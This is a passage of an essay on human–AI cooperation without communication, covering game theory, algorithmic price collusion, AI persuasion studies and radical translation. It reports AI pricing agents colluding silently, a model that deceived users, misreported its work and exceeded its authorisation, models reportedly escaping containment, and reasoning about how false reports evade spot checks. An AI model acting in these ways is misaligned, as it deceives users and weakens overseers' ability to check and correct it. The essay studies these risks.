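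Misreading an act can do a lot of damage to cooperation under tit for tat. If both players use the strategy and B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, B defects in the next round and A retaliates in the one after. They then keep alternating between cooperation and defection, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. In the trenches, a salvo once landed during a friendly exchange between a British company and a Saxon one. A German climbed up and shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt," and blamed the Prussian artillery. An apology like this is hard to make without words. According to Axelrod, cycles of revenge also tended to die out because many shots missed, so they may last longer when weapons are accurate.

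It is doubtful that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. In Axelrod's account, killing the enemy was always better in the short run, since it weakened a unit that might attack later. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects, in a post on the political science site Good Authority, that not shooting was safer, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get the men to shoot. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in a 1986 review. A reader of Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) replied that the game went on for months or years, but the objection is about what a soldier gained by firing on any given day. If Gelman and Gowa are right, the truces show that enemies can cooperate without communicating when restraint benefits each of them immediately. They are much weaker evidence that enemies can do so when attacking would benefit them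 more in the short run.

Goldstein doubts that tit for tat would work between humans and AI systems in any case, because a player can repay an act in kind only if it has a similar act available. This condition seems stricter than reciprocity requires. The Germans answered one rifle grenade with three, and a person can train a dog with biscuits although the dog has none to give back. The response only has to matter to the other party, and that party has to connect the response with its own earlier act.

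But nobody knows what would matter to a varelse. If an AI closed a port and people cut the power to one of its data centres in response, the AI might see that as a punishment, an unprovoked attack or something unimportant. People might also misread the AI's first move. The pequeninos killed Pipo to honour him, and a strict player of tit for tat would have killed a pequenino in return.

### Thinking alike

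Reciprocity also needs repeated encounters, and some dilemmas occur only once. *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), by the computer scientists Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein, examines what agents can achieve in a single encounter. The usual argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma assumes that B's choice stays the same whatever A does. The paper considers other assumptions about independence and examines which *decision procedure* is rational, rather than which act. If A and B follow the same procedure in a symmetric game, they will do the same thing. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so a rational procedure will cooperate.

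The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called such reasoning *superrationality* in 1983 and tested it on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others, with the payoffs above in dollars. The six who cooperated earned $15 each, and the fourteen who defected earned $43 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The friends shared a language and culture, but most still did not trust the others to reason as Hofstadter hoped.

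To find how similar A and B must be, let *r* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 3*r* to A, and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way, because A's choice is evidence about what B will do but does not cause it, and A would still earn 2 more by defecting if B cooperates. Even those who accept the reasoning need grounds for thinking that the other mind works like theirs. A person facing a varelse has no such grounds, and so cannot tell whether *r* is above 5/7.

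Computer programs can inspect each other instead of making this guess. Suppose that each player hands in a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players hand it in, both get 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program will then defect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a stable pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004. A more flexible program could cooperate with differently written ones after proving that they would cooperate in return.

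This solution suits machines that can inspect each other's internals, and it may allow AI systems to cooperate in ways that people cannot. Humans can't hand over their code, and they can interpret only some of an AI's activations. An AI's ability to predict people well would not be enough on its own. If the AI cooperated exactly when it expected people to, people would have good reason to cooperate, but only if they knew the AI decided this way. Both sides would therefore need some insight into the other. Speech requires less, since two people can arrange to meet at noon without knowing anything about how each other's minds work.

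Similarity can even make coordination harder. Suppose two identical robots must leave a burning building through two narrow doors, and will block each other if they choose the same one. If they reason identically, they will choose the same door. If each tosses a coin instead, they will still block each other half the time. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) treats this as the case of several equally good plans, which the pair's earlier work without communication could not handle. A very small message would be enough. If each robot can tell the other its ID number, and both follow a rule that the lower number goes left, they will never block each other.

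The same paper contains a "solution" to the prisoner's dilemma, but it works because the agents' promises are binding, not because they talk. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept. Any outcome on every list becomes a deal that all of them must carry out, so no agent can defect after agreeing. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that suitably rational agents will agree to cooperate under these rules. Only experiments can settle whether talk helps without binding promises. In the doors example, no promise is necessary, because a robot that knows where the other is going has no reason to go the same way.

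Humans and an AI that cannot communicate could fail to coordinate even when they want the same outcome. Suppose that a power grid is failing and will recover only if exactly one of them cuts demand. Neither has a reason to lie, but without a signal they may both act or both wait. They might avoid this if it were obvious to both that the faster one should act. If they had time for several attempts, they could also vary their behaviour until only one of them acted. Being unable to communicate therefore does the most harm when they have only one chance.

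### Prices that rise without an agreement

Trial and error requires the least understanding of all. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation, where a situation is what the sellers charged recently. Suppose the entry for some price is 50. The program charges that price, earns 6 and arrives in a situation whose best entry is 54. If money in the next period counts for 95 per cent as much as money now, this trial puts the price's value at 6 + 0.95 × 54 = 57.3. A program with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry a tenth of the way from 50 to 57.3, which gives 50.73. The program also occasionally tries a random price, in case a better one exists.

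Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they sent each other no messages. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they charged somewhat less than a monopolist would but much more than competing firms should. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as the mark of genuine collusion, because high prices alone could mean the programs had simply failed to learn. The effect weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

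These programs shared no language and represented their rival only as a number in a table. In that respect, learned coordination could extend to a varelse, much as evolution produced the partnership between ants and caterpillars. But the programs needed a stable environment, a common measure of success and an enormous number of harmless mistakes. Humans and a powerful AI could perhaps learn this way to share a road network or an electricity market, though they could hardly learn to avoid war by trial and error.

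The results are also less general than they may appear. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven conventional learning methods in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended close to the competitive price. Language models kept prices high even there if they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Models that received summaries and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds drifted down towards the competitive price when they played each other. As in the trenches, it seems to help if each party can see exactly what the other has just done.

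Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), copies of a small reasoning model started within five cents of the competitive price and colluded without communicating in a game of 300 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tested five firms run by GPT-4 in a market where they chose quantities instead of prices. The firms kept prices above the competitive level, although they would have come within 1 per cent of the competitive outcome in six steps if each had made its best response to the others. According to the paper, this is evidence that they were colluding rather than failing to find the competitive outcome.

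The people harmed by this cooperation are the customers. There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The law offers customers little help. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, so high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful. The paper also finds that Q-learning firms can become stuck at high prices without a punishment scheme, so an investigator who looked for punishments would miss these cases.

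Developers of more dangerous AI systems could face the same difficulty. They might read every message between their systems and find nothing suspicious, just as the generals found no grounds for a court-martial in a badly aimed shell. AI systems that cooperate without communicating could therefore endanger people whether or not the systems can talk to humans.

Differences between the machines provide some protection. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language models priced 22 per cent above the competitive benchmark. When one had access to more of the market's history than the other, the figure fell to 7 per cent, and a language model paired with a Q-learning program did not coordinate at all. Goldstein recommends using many different AI designs because systems that think in very different ways might find it hard to revolt together, just as a mob of twenty that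 cannot coordinate can fail to overpower a man with six bullets.

But differences between machines do not reliably prevent silent coordination. Bichler and colleagues also paired language models that were set up differently. Sometimes one model held its price near the maximum while the other learned to price just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. Where differences do prevent silent coordination between machines, they also make it less likely between people and an AI, because people would differ from the AI more than two pricing programs differ from each other.

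## The view that an AI that can talk is the more dangerous one

So far, an AI's ability to talk has mostly counted in people's favour, because they could use it to make deals, explain accidents or calm fears. A misaligned AI could also use it to persuade people to act against their own interests, recruit helpers or give false assurances about what it was doing. A mute AI might win undeserved trust by behaving well while watched, but it could do little else of this kind.

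If two AI systems differ only in whether they can talk to humans, the talking one can do anything the mute one can, because it can choose to keep quiet. The mute one can act only through the machines it controls, while the talking one may also gain the use of whatever its listeners control, such as a bank account or a laboratory. A mute AI that runs a power grid can black out a city, but it can't persuade an engineer to connect it to a second grid. The view therefore seems true by definition, but people can also do more with an AI they can talk to, so it matters which side gains more from the conversation.

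### Language as a form of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have. An AI that excelled at it could recruit human supporters and persuade governments or companies to do what it wanted, even if it could build nothing itself. In a well-known thought experiment, a confined AI that can only exchange text with its keeper talks the keeper into letting it out.

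In the April 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari is more concerned with whole societies. Harari thinks AI's command of language is the threat people didn't expect, because they had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. He argues that money and human rights exist because people tell stories and write laws about them, so a machine that tells stories well can interfere with what holds a society together. In passages quoted by the economics site Econlib, Harari imagines AI tools mass-producing political content and fake news for the 2024 American election, and writing the scriptures of new cults.

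The machines Harari describes don't need goals of their own, because a campaign manager or a cult leader could supply them. That makes the danger easier to believe in, but it also means much of the danger comes from the people giving the orders. Bostrom's argument depends on an AI that has its own goals and is unusually good at getting people to help it achieve them.

An AI that can talk can ask many people for help. If it separately asked 1,000 people for help they ought to refuse, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. But if each person also had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the request, somebody would almost certainly report it. The AI's chance of getting help without being reported therefore depends a good deal on how persuasive it is with each person.

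### Arguing with 77,000 people

When Bostrom wrote, nobody could measure this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online against either another person or the language model GPT-4. When the model had basic personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

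A much larger set of experiments suggests that such tailoring adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and everyone rated the statement again. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence helped more, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

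GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. An AI that could hold a conversation would therefore have an advantage over one that could only issue statements.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the listener's mind, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore not confined to a few large companies.

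### Beating the debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The best human persuaders were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions and chose the topics they expected to argue best. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

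| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 selected amateurs | the best of 1,154 in a tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | a further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | instructions to use information | about 12.9 |

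The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that a developer worried about persuasion could limit how much and how fast an AI writes, though users who want long answers would lose something.

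In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the sum is small and the cause is good.

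These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid studies, and it is hard to get strangers elsewhere to read attentively for a quarter of an hour. Above all, changing somebody's view of a government policy is much easier than getting them to help a machine against their own interests. The experiments show that, in writing, AI can out-argue skilled people, which is worrying, but they don't test anything close to the manipulation that Bostrom had in mind.

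### Whether the persuasive models lied

The more persuasive models were often less accurate, though the pattern has exceptions. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all AI claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Choosing the most persuasive reply also lowered accuracy in the freely available models, by about 2 points. In the combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated would be most persuasive, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

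But among models that had received the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce a great many facts runs out of accurate ones.

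That is only partly reassuring, because the listeners couldn't tell the difference. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. An AI trying to persuade people therefore doesn't need to lie, but it loses little if it does.

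### False reports about its own work

People can look up a claim about government policy, but they often have to rely on an AI's own account of what it has just done for them. Developers' findings are more troubling here than the persuasion experiments, because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. In its documents on GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI estimated that 2.1 per cent of the model's reasoned answers in typical use were deceptive in some way, for example because the model claimed to have done something it hadn't. The figure for an earlier model, o3, was 4.8 per cent.

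A newer model did not continue this improvement. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

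False reports like these don't prove that a model has a plan. A model that has learned to produce satisfying summaries may describe an unfinished task as finished only because satisfying summaries describe finished tasks. But the harm to someone who relies on the summary can be the same either way. A mute system could leave its user unaware of what it had done, but it could not give them a detailed, confident account of something that never happened.

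### An alien that speaks good English

Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) is about a speaker of this sort. The crew of a human spaceship approaches an enormous alien vessel, which greets them in English and calls itself Rorschach. It has learned the language from human broadcasts, and it chats fluently about family and visitors. The ship's linguist, Susan James, grows suspicious and sends it sentences with several meanings. She writes that "our cousins lie about the family tree" and adds, "We do not like annoying cousins." The first could mean that the cousins tell lies or that they lie on the ground, and the second that the humans dislike cousins who are annoying or that they dislike annoying their cousins. Rorschach doesn't notice the ambiguity and asks to hear more about the tree.

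James concludes that Rorschach is matching patterns without understanding them. The crew compare it to a Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who can't read Chinese answers messages in it by following rules for combining symbols. Rorschach is a strange case under the definition of communication used here, because humans can interpret its sentences but may learn nothing from them about what it thinks or wants.

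Rorschach's fluency misleads the crew at first by suggesting that they are dealing with somebody rather like themselves. Once they decide that nobody is really speaking, some of them dismiss its increasingly angry warnings to stay away as empty noise, and Rorschach later cripples their ship. A speaker's words can predict what it will do even if it doesn't understand them, just as a smoke alarm can warn of a fire without understanding fire. People in danger mostly need to know whether the words predict what the speaker will do.

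The crew eventually suspect that human speech started the conflict. An intelligence without a self would mistake human broadcasts for useful messages and waste effort decoding them, because they contain nothing it could use. It might reasonably treat them as an attack, in which case humanity would have been safer staying silent.

In *When Speech Is an Assault* (2019), CD Covington, a writer who trained as a linguist, doubts that the novel's aliens could learn a language just by listening in, without interacting with its speakers or knowing their culture. That objection looks weaker now that language models have learned fluent English mostly from recorded text, though that text also explains the culture at great length. James's test is also dated. Covington notes that people used such ambiguous sentences to test language software, but a current model would very probably notice the double meanings.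 Passing the test would still reveal little about the model's goals, since a program can understand an apology and write a good one without being more careful next time.

### What people gain from a machine that talks

Speech also gives people ways to control an AI. They can ask it what it is doing, tell it what they want in ordinary words and correct it when it is wrong. With a mute system, they would have to build in every instruction beforehand, or watch what it did and guess why.

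GPT-6.1 Astra offers evidence for and against this view. It exceeded its authority, which would have been just as much of a problem in a mute model. Part of the problem was that it talked too little, because it carried on when it should have asked. Only a talking system could have given inaccurate reports, but those reports also gave OpenAI something to compare with what the model had actually done. OpenAI's safety overview of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring everything the model does during a task, including the reasoning it writes down. That reasoning may not reflect the calculation behind it, but a mute model would not produce any for people to read.

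Repeated false reports are also risky for the AI. Suppose it completes 200 tasks a week and misreports 2 per cent of them, and its user checks a random tenth of its reports. The user's chance of catching at least one of the four false reports in a week is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, rising to about 81 per cent over four weeks. This assumes that a check always exposes the falsehood, that the AI doesn't know which reports the user will check, and that the user keeps checking, which is hard to do when 98 reports out of 100 are true. An AI would probably win undeserved trust most easily by reporting truthfully often enough that the user stops checking.

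Persuasive AI can also help people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations with AI have led some people to give up conspiracy theories, and that a small charity could use a persuasive AI to compete with richer rivals. But those rivals could use it too, as could the company that decides which positions its models will argue for.

### A crash without a word

Some of the most serious recent incidents reportedly involved no persuasion. The Free Press Journal mentions two OpenAI models that escaped containment and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in 2026. Both could talk, but the harm came from what they did to computers. A much older case shows that programs unable to talk to people can also do serious harm.

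On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down by about 9 per cent. Two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported their investigation of this "Flash Crash" in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. According to their account, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which the firm had carried out partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

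The rule could make the program sell faster even when no new buyers had appeared. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. If that doubled the volume to 200,000, the program would try to sell 18,000. Between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m., the price fell by about 3 per cent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In 14 seconds shortly after 2.45, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their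 price began to recover.

The crash resembled persuasion in one respect. The selling program treated a large number of trades as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, just as people in the 2026 experiments responded to a large number of claims whether or not the claims were true. In both cases, a quantity that is usually a good sign was misleading. The trading programs were also signalling to each other through their orders, although they were not communicating with humans.

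To do harm by persuasion, an AI needs the cooperation of somebody who could refuse, ask a question or consult a friend. The trading programs already had permission to buy and sell, so once the crash had started, it could continue without anyone's agreement, and it was nearly over before anyone could have discussed it. The firm that chose the rule wanted to protect itself against losses, not to cause a crash. An AI that cannot talk is therefore most dangerous where people have already given it control over something important, while one that can talk may be dangerous even with very little control.

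The two kinds of AI need different precautions. An automatic limit that took effect within seconds helped with the trading programs, and a rule that took account of price would have helped too. A program that could ask "The price has fallen 3 per cent in four minutes, should I go on?" might have done less damage, if it had asked and somebody had been there to answer. To resist persuasion, people need time and an independent source of facts. A delay of a few days before an important decision would let them check what the AI had told them, and some of its influence would probably have worn off by then. Without a delay, someone who gives money or votes on the day of the conversation can't take it back when the opinion fades.

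## Whether a capable mind could be beyond all translation

Anyone who treats an AI that cannot communicate as a special danger assumes that some dangerous minds might be impossible to talk to. If no such minds could exist, people would face only the familiar problem of dealing with parties that lie, threaten or keep quiet. Two arguments suggest that none could exist. The first, from the philosophy of language, is that people would have no reason to call something speech or thought if they could never interpret it. The second is that an AI clever enough to outwit people would have to know them well enough to talk to them.

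### Starting from a rabbit

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) asked how a linguist could begin translating a language with no dictionary or interpreter, using only the speakers' behaviour. He called this *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tries the word as a question when another rabbit appears, or an owl, noting each time whether the speaker agrees. The linguist is trying to find the *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai", which is everything that would prompt the speaker to agree to it and everything that would prompt the speaker to reject it. If much the same things would make the linguist agree to or reject "Rabbit", the linguist can translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit".

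The match is never perfect. A speaker may agree after glimpsing only moving grass, because he has also seen a fly that hovers around the local rabbits. Or he may say no with the rabbit's ears in plain sight, because he thinks the linguist is asking whether it can be shot. Quine's linguist attributes such cases to interference and accepts a match that is close enough.

This method requires very little common ground. Suppose an AI trained only on a power grid's signals sends one pattern of pulses when the grid's frequency falls and another when it rises. Engineers can measure the frequency themselves, so they could work out what both patterns mean even if the AI did not know that people existed. But the two sides must be able to detect some of the same things, and the speaker must answer sincerely.

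AI researchers already meet a mild form of the problem when they train several programs to work together and the programs develop their own code. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes an algorithm that searches the programs' messages for recurring patterns and derives rules of meaning from them. According to the paper, few researchers have studied how to interpret these codes. Researchers who try have an easier job than Quine's linguist, because they chose the task and can rerun it as often as they like.

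Quine's famous sceptical conclusion is that a language can be translated in more than one way with no fact to settle which is right, not that some languages are untranslatable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. If one linguist translates a word as "rabbit", another could therefore translate it as "undetached rabbit part" and get exactly the same answers from speakers, and a hunter could aim equally well using either translation.

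Translations that agree only most of the time are more worrying. Suppose an AI's concept of harm differs from the human one in one case in 1,000. Developers who compare the two on 1,000 randomly chosen cases have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no difference. If the AI then judges a million cases, it will depart from the human concept in about 1,000 of them.

### Davidson's case against untranslatable languages

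Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) asks whether a language that nobody could translate into ours would be a language at all. Davidson thought that any evidence that people can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. But he didn't rest his answer on this, because on its own it just makes translatability part of the definition of language.

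He supports it partly by appealing to the close tie between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to be taken to believe it. An observer who can't translate the words has little basis for attributing such a specific belief to the speaker, and so little basis for calling the sounds an assertion.

Davidson also rejected two other tests for recognising an untranslatable language. The first was whether it organises the world. Organising the world means arranging the things in it, just as organising a closet means arranging its shoes and shirts, and a language that arranged the same things as English would have a lot in common with English. The second test was whether the language fits the evidence. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are true, so the alien language would consist of sentences that were mostly true but untranslatable. Davidson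 replied that we don't understand truth separately from translation. On the logician Alfred Tarski's account, an English theory of truth for German has to imply statements such as "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

Partial failures of translation make more sense, because they stand out against a background of success. If a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight admires the "handsome yawl", the friend probably uses "yawl" to mean ketch. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, a policy known as *charity*. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), the interpreter also looks for something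 in the surroundings that causes both the speaker's words and the interpreter's own reaction. An interpreter using this method could not discover that a speaker's concepts and beliefs were radically different from the interpreter's own.

Davidson considers the objection that people might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though Plutonian is too different from English for people to translate it themselves. He answers that people would then have to ask how they knew that the Saturnian was translating anything. They may soon face this question if they ask a familiar AI to explain a strange one. If the explanation made no sense, they couldn't tell whether the strange AI was truly alien or the interpreter was incompetent or lying.

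### What an uninterpretable machine could still do

Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion is about what people could judge, and he explicitly declines to infer that all speakers share one set of concepts. If people could never interpret an AI, they would have no reason to call it a speaker or credit it with complex thoughts, but it could still cut off their electricity. Refusing to call it a mind would only mean classing it with storms and epidemics instead of with varelse.

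Davidson also doesn't address how long interpretation takes. If people needed thirty years to work out an AI's language, that language would be translatable, but the translation would come too late if the AI acted within a week. A speaker who lies systematically also defeats the method, because the interpreter has to know which sentences the speaker holds true.

The short answer is also open to doubt. Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025) used data on pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses, to simulate alien signals that had evolved to stand out from them. They argue that astronomers could recognise such a signal as a product of selection without deciphering it. If so, people could have evidence that something is communication without evidence that they could ever interpret it. Davidson could reply that evolving to stand out doesn't make a signal speech, since a flower's colours also evolved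 to stand out and don't express any beliefs.

Other signals might escape notice. In the University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a doctoral student in computer science describes "self-modifying communication", in which messages change the rules for reading later messages. In the student's invented example, a sender transmits "I like like". The repetition prompts the receiver to predict the rest, and the prediction updates a model that both sides share, so the next prediction will differ. An outsider might hear only noise, and present tools for detecting communication rely on the rules staying fixed. The student stresses that this is formally possible but that present AI systems are not known to do it. One error would also corrupt everything that followed, and AI agents in simulations tend to settle on stable conventions.

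Many modern car keys send a new code at each press, so a thief who records one code can't predict the next. But an engineer who could read the key's memory could predict them all. Self-modifying messages would likewise be hard to read from outside but still translatable, and developers who can record an AI's activations have more than the messages to work from.

### Lions, oceans and a letter from the stars

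Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On a common reading, words get their meaning from a way of life, and a lion's is too different from ours. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, are fairly optimistic about understanding lions, which seem to them a lot like us in many relevant ways. In their view, pets are even more like us, and the living ocean in Lem's novel *Solaris* is much less like us, since it doesn't obviously have anything like human goals.

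Scientists in the novel have studied this ocean for generations without exchanging any ideas with it. Then it begins to make living copies of people, including the narrator's dead wife, from the memories of a research station's crew. Nobody can tell whether the copies are gifts, experiments or something else. The ocean evidently has detailed access to human minds, but this doesn't help either side explain itself.

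The scientists in *His Master's Voice* have even less evidence, because they can't watch what the senders of the neutrino message do. They use part of the message as a recipe for a strange substance, but never learn whether the senders meant it as one. Quine's linguist would have the same problem with only a recording of the word "Gavagai" and no chance to see the rabbits it was said about.

Cappelen and Dever think it plausible that AI systems have no appetites or fears, which would make them less like us than a lion is. But people build these systems to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, or ducks from everything else, so some of their abilities are familiar.

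### Contents that no human concept matches

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. They suppose that an AI analyzes medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a single factor. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples of things that have this factor. The factor may be real and deadly, but no human word covers all three. Some researchers use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction like this, which a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept.

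Davidson could accept this example, because people and the AI both pick out patients and birds, and one missing concept is easy to understand against that background. In a second, more extreme example, an AI that makes maps is free to improve its own methods. It gradually adopts strange geometries and mixes distance with time and politics until nobody can recognise the results as maps. Davidson would ask why anyone should still call them maps.

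Cappelen and Dever agree that people shouldn't see meaning everywhere. If somebody says that a pet rock is announcing snow because of where its quartz crystals lie, a listener can fairly ask what the crystals have to do with snow. Anyone who claims that something has content must show that the content plays a suitable role, for instance in explaining action. This suggests an answer to Davidson. If delivery vans that steer by the unreadable maps keep arriving at the right houses, there is good reason to think the maps represent the streets, even if no human can ever follow the maps.

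The paper gives two reasons why radical translation might fail with an AI. Human concepts might all sort things differently from the AI's, or the AI might have no beliefs and desires to interpret. The second reason has weakened since Cappelen and Dever wrote about systems like GPT-3, which only continued a text. Current AI agents pursue a task for hours and try another approach when one fails, which gives an interpreter much more behavior to interpret. It is also hard to see how an AI could be misaligned without having something like desires.

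An AI could write fluent English whose content is still alien to us. Cappelen and Dever's earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), describes a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, which has ten layers of 128 units each and about 150,000 connections. When she points to the number 13,483 in the middle and asks what it has to do with her, the bank first insists that it means nothing by itself. In the later paper, they add that even if an AI printed "Lucie is high risk", it might not mean by those words what English speakers mean.

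They offer two ways to cope when translation fails. In *bridging*, people look for a concept of their own with a similar function. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their meanings differ slightly, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand well enough. In *integration*, people adopt the AI's concept. They might call the deadly factor "gloobish" and learn from examples what counts. Defining "gloobish" as whatever makes the AI's red light flash would be much easier, but it would teach them hardly anything. They could still avoid whatever set off the light, which may be all that somebody in danger needs.

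### A mind that could speak if it wished

The argument from capability doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. To outwit people, an AI has to predict how they will react to what it does. People react to sentences, among other things, so an AI that predicts well enough can work out which sentence would make a guard open a door, and would stay silent only by choice.

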